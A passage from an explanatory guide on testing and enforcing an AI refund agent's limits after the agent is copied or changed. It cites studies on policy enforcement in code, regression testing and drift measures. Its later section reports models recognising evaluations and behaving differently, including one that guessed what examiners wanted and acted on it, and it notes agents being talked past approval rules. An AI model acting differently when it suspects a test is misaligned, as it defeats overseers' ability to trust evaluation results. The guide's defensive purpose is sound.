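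A change in an agent's circumstances can also stop a rule from applying. Suppose the retailer starts sending large orders in several parcels, each with its own refund claim. A $900 order now produces five claims of $180, and the refund agent pays them all without asking a supervisor. The nightly comparisons still find no difference, because the agent's prompt, tools and permissions are exactly those the director approved.

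A team can detect some of these changes by also recording and checking the assumptions behind an approval. The refund agent's card could state that each order produces one claim and that about 5% of claims go to a supervisor. If that share fell to zero, the head of payments would have a reason to investigate even though no file had changed. But people can write down only the assumptions they know they are making. Tests of the agent's behavior can reveal others, and an expiry date on the approval would require a new review even if no alarm had gone off.

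## How can an inherited limit be tested or enforced after a change?

To test whether a changed agent would pay a $900 refund without asking, a team can put it in that situation and watch what it does. Comparing the agent's files with the approved version can't show this. The team can also write code that blocks the payment, so that less depends on the agent's choice. For both, the team needs a more exact statement of the limit than most prompts contain.

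### From a sentence to test cases

The refund agent's prompt contains the rule "Ask a supervisor before using the single-refund tool for more than $200". To test it, the team has to decide when the rule applies and what would break it. They could decide that it applies whenever the agent is about to send a customer money, with any tool, and that the agent breaks it if a payment brings the total refunded on one order above $200 and no supervisor has approved that total.

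This wording also includes batch payments and orders split into several claims, which the original rule did not cover. Counting by order will send more claims to supervisors, so the operations director should agree to it before an engineer writes it down.

The test cases follow from the definition:

| Situation | Correct conduct |
|---|---|
| One refund of $200 | Pay without asking |
| One refund of $201 | Ask first |
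| A file of 50 refunds, one of them for $900 | Hold the $900 refund and ask |
| Five claims of $180 on one order | Ask before the second payment |
| A customer writes that a supervisor has already agreed | Ask anyway |
| A supervisor approved $250, but the claim is now $900 | Ask again |

The $200 case is needed because an agent that asked about every refund would pass all the other cases. A limit with several conditions needs at least one case for each condition, so the takeover check needs a case for every sign on its list. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on assistants in cars, similarly splits compound rules until each rule has one condition and one remedy.

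### The same limit in code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In their example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the software then asks the user to confirm. The refund limit has the same structure:

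```
before any tool pays refunds:
    for each order in the request:
        total = refunds already paid + refunds requested now
        if total > 200 and no supervisor has approved this total:
            hold the payment and ask a supervisor
```

Which tools this code covers depends on where it runs. If it runs in the agent's harness and checks a list of named tools, a new batch tool will bypass the code just as it bypassed the prompt. If it runs in the payment service, it would cover every tool that uses the service, as the card rule does.

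The code also needs a reliable record of approvals. If it accepted the agent's word that a supervisor had agreed, a customer could get a refund by persuading the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. Each approval covers one attempt, so when a booking in one test failed because of a formatting error, the gate blocked the agent from retrying without asking the customer again. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the supervisor would have to give approval through their own login.

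### How much enforcement helps

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, turned the instruction files of 12 software projects into 788 checks. Some block forbidden commands, and others examine the code an agent writes and report violations to the agent. Yu and colleagues translated the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules for their gate. In both studies, the comparison agents had the same rules in their prompts.

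| Test | Measure | Rules in the prompt only | Rules also enforced outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, 300 coding tasks | Finished changes with no detected violation | 67.0% | 88.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Data-changing actions that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, shop | Data-changing actions that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |

Sharma's figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the checks that scored the final code had already given the agent up to five rounds of feedback. The 88.3% measures agreement with the checks, which can differ from agreement with the written rules. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they confirmed 82.8%. Enforcement didn't reduce the share of bugs that agents fixed, which was 57.3% with it and 53.0% without it.

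Sharma also tested an AI critic that reviewed the code against the instructions, and reports only 50.3% compliance for it. That number is doubtful because the paper gives the same count of clean changes, 151 of 300, and the same average number of violations when the critic does the scoring. The 50.3% may therefore also come from the critic's own scoring.

Yu and colleagues avoided the circularity by scoring both groups with a separate, hand-written set of rules. Their airline agent completed 116 data-changing actions with the gate and 353 without it. But the share of runs that completed the task without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6% with the gate, so the low violation rate doesn't simply mean that the agent had stopped working. The researchers' employer hasn't released the software, but they published every rule it enforced.

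The airline rules still worked after a change of model, which is the most useful result for a copied agent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same ten rules cut violations from 86.9% to 7.1%. The 7.1% figure is imprecise because it comes from two violations in 28 actions.

AgentSpec's hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs in one test and every hazardous action by a simulated household robot in another. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the rules could fail to stop a new kind of hazard.

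Enforcing a rule can interfere much more with ordinary tasks when the agent's job resembles what the rule forbids. On a set of workplace messaging tasks, Yu and colleagues allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often involved passing things on to a channel or link it had found while reading.

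Outside checks that rely on another model are less dependable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a model predict the consequences of each action and block risky ones. In digital office tasks, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points for all four agents, but three of them completed less work, and token use rose about sixfold. Results on household tasks were mixed. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the improvement came from interrupting the agent.

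### When the translation is wrong

Code enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from the two policies, and automatic checks found structural faults in 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the shop drafts. One draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the tools for identifying customers. Another rule was structurally valid but reversed the policy's meaning. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue.

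The researchers caught the second error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The payments team could likewise replay the new code on last month's refunds. If it would have held half of them, somebody has probably misread the limit.

Replay is worse at finding missing rules. Of the 40 violations that remained in the simulated shop, 21 broke two parts of the policy that the software had never translated. Nine others involved a tool for changing a customer's address that the confirmation rule should have covered but didn't. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that enforcement can't restore a condition the formal rule omits, and recommends checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule.

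According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody can directly verify that a text and its formal version would always lead to the same decision, because the text is ambiguous. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec, it turned an instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would have stopped a robot from watering plants. It also tended to protect only the sensitive files named in its examples. A person should therefore compare each rule with the sentence it came from.

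### Tests that travel with a fork

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that a team reruns after each change. If the payments team had stored its cases with the refund agent, anyone who copied the agent would also have received a testable description of its limits. The gift-shop team could still have removed the data rule. But a test in which a colleague asks the agent for unhappy customers to target with a discount might then have failed, and someone would have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

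Each test case should name the limit it tests and the reason for that limit, or the next team may delete a failing test as easily as a line of the prompt. Real incidents make good test cases. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run and later replays part of it from the recording while running the changed part live. On six recorded failures, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard. The model's replies were simulated, so the result shows that the method works for code around a model. After a prompt edit, the team would have to run the model again.

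A team can also check the test suite itself. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a program to see whether its tests fail. Deleting one constraint at a time can reveal missing tests as well as unneeded rules. If every test still passes without the data rule, the suite may have no test for it.

A test written for the parent can pass in a fork without testing the limit. Suppose the $200 test counts large payments made through the single-refund tool without approval. The subscriptions team's copy no longer has that tool, so the count is zero and the test passes. The test report should show how often the agent had an opportunity to break each limit. Yu and colleagues did this for attacks, crediting their gate only when the agent had tried to make the forbidden call.

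Some tests are more likely to still work after an agent's tools change because they compare related situations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends this method, called metamorphic testing, for agents whose exact output varies between runs. For example, if a $900 claim needs approval, splitting it into five parts shouldn't remove that requirement, whichever tool pays it.

### A drift score and what it hides

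Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)].

Here x is a request and g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different types for the same request. A team estimates it from a regression suite. If 12 of 200 cases have a different type of outcome after an update, the estimate of D is 6%.

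Suppose only three of those 200 cases involve a refund above $200. After one update, the agent sends 12 routine claims to a supervisor that it used to pay itself, so D is 6%. After a different update, it pays all three large refunds without asking and changes nothing else, so D is 3/200, or 1.5%. A team that investigated only scores above 5% would examine the version that asks for approval too often and release the one that breaks the refund limit. Reporting the results for each limit separately would show that the agent's behavior had changed in all three cases above $200.

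The score also doesn't detect changes within a type of outcome. An agent that declines a refund and one that declines it while revealing another customer's address are both classified as declining. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring the content as well. They present D as a way to find cases worth inspecting, since a changed outcome can be an improvement. They haven't tested it in an experiment.

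Because agents vary from run to run, a team should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 10 of the 200 cases, 12 differences after an update are weak evidence that anything has changed.

### How little a clean result proves

Kicker's repaired prompt had no violations in 84 attack runs on one model. If an agent breaks a limit with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate. For 84 runs, the bound is 3.5%, and the usual shortcut, 3/n, gives 3.6%.

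| Independent runs without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that skipped approval on 3.5% of large refunds would pay about 35 of every 1,000 without it. Passing the three relevant cases in the 200-case suite, run once each, would be very weak evidence that the failure rate is low.

Repeating the same cases adds less information than the number of runs suggests. Suppose a team gets its 84 runs by running 28 cases three times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given case. The team then has only 28 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10%. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent runs. New cases therefore usually add more information than further repeats, although repeats do show whether a particular failure is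 occasional.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. A thief will look for a situation the team didn't think of, and repeating the existing tests can't measure how often the agent would fail there.

Bhardwaj suggests a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to tell. Most tests of limits that rarely come into play would probably get this verdict. It is more informative than a pass, and it gives the team a reason to put the limit in code.

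### Tests that the model recognises

An agent may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally, at least to some degree. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model has significant awareness of being evaluated, which it does not always state, and that Sonnet 5 mentions such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

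Recognising a test could bias the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fit the first pattern. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This comparison can't show that suspicion made the model safer, since the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. In another episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the examiners wanted it to pour the liquid, and then did so.

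Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and other work in which it had little effect on the answers of open models. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction to its test results.

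A company that changes an agent can check whether its tests look artificial to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions that it is being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Cases based on real refund claims should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The payment service's code applies the same rule whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

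### Limits on fairness, tact and purpose

Some limits have no exact test. ContextCov blocks forbidden commands, but when a rule depends on the intent behind code, it relies on a model's judgment and only issues a warning. The gate built by Yu and colleagues doesn't cover an agent's statements.

A rule such as "treat customers fairly" is hard to test, partly because a single conversation may not show a violation. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts messages to patients and uses systematically different language for some groups. Each message might be acceptable by itself. A team could give the refund agent the same complaint under different names and compare the replies, but a person still has to judge whether a difference matters and whether something relevant explains it.

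The refund agent's data rule is somewhere in between. A team could break it into smaller questions, such as whether the colleague's request concerns an open refund and whether the answer relies on private messages. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into small questions like these for a model to answer. Its verdicts barely changed over repeated runs, whereas reasoning models that judged the whole policy changed a substantial share of theirs.

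People must also decide what a rule means. The airline policy required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's actions broke the rules if each change needs its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" can cover several announced changes. Testing cannot determine which reading is right, so the policy's owner has to decide.

Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers, including experts, rely too much on automated suggestions. When reviewing replies for tact and fairness, it would probably be better for people to judge a sample before they see the software's assessment.

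### How much to retest after each edit

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, one full check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testing simple agents is far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each. In those experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

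Even so, few teams will run thousands of tests after correcting a typo. Abbas and colleagues argue that a system should spend its resources according to the consequences of an error, with fixed ceilings for severe harms that a good average can't offset. For the refund agent, that might lead to a schedule like this one:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| Spelling or layout | Every limit case once |
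| Tone or working instructions | Every limit case five times, including cases with pressure |
| New sign of account takeover | The same, plus new cases for that sign |
| New tool or permission | New cases for everything the agent can now do, then the full suite |
| New model | The full suite with many repeats, plus human review of a sample |
| Removed or loosened limit | A decision by the limit's owner, then the full suite |

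If an agent had 20 test cases for its limits, running each case five times would take 100 runs. At three cents per run, the tests would cost $3, which a team could afford after every edit. At $5 per run, they would cost $500, and the team would have a reason to group small edits, provided it tested the group before release.

The schedule includes every limit case even for trivial edits because a small edit can have a large effect, as Grok's prompt changes showed. The person making the edit may also misjudge its category. Software could assign the category instead, treating any change to a sentence linked to a constraint as a possible loosening until the owner has looked at it.

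Moving a limit into code reduces the testing needed after later changes. Editing the refund agent's prompt doesn't change the payment service, so the team doesn't need hundreds of model runs to confirm that the service still rejects an unapproved $900 refund. The team only needs to attempt one payment with test money to confirm that the new copy is still connected to that service.
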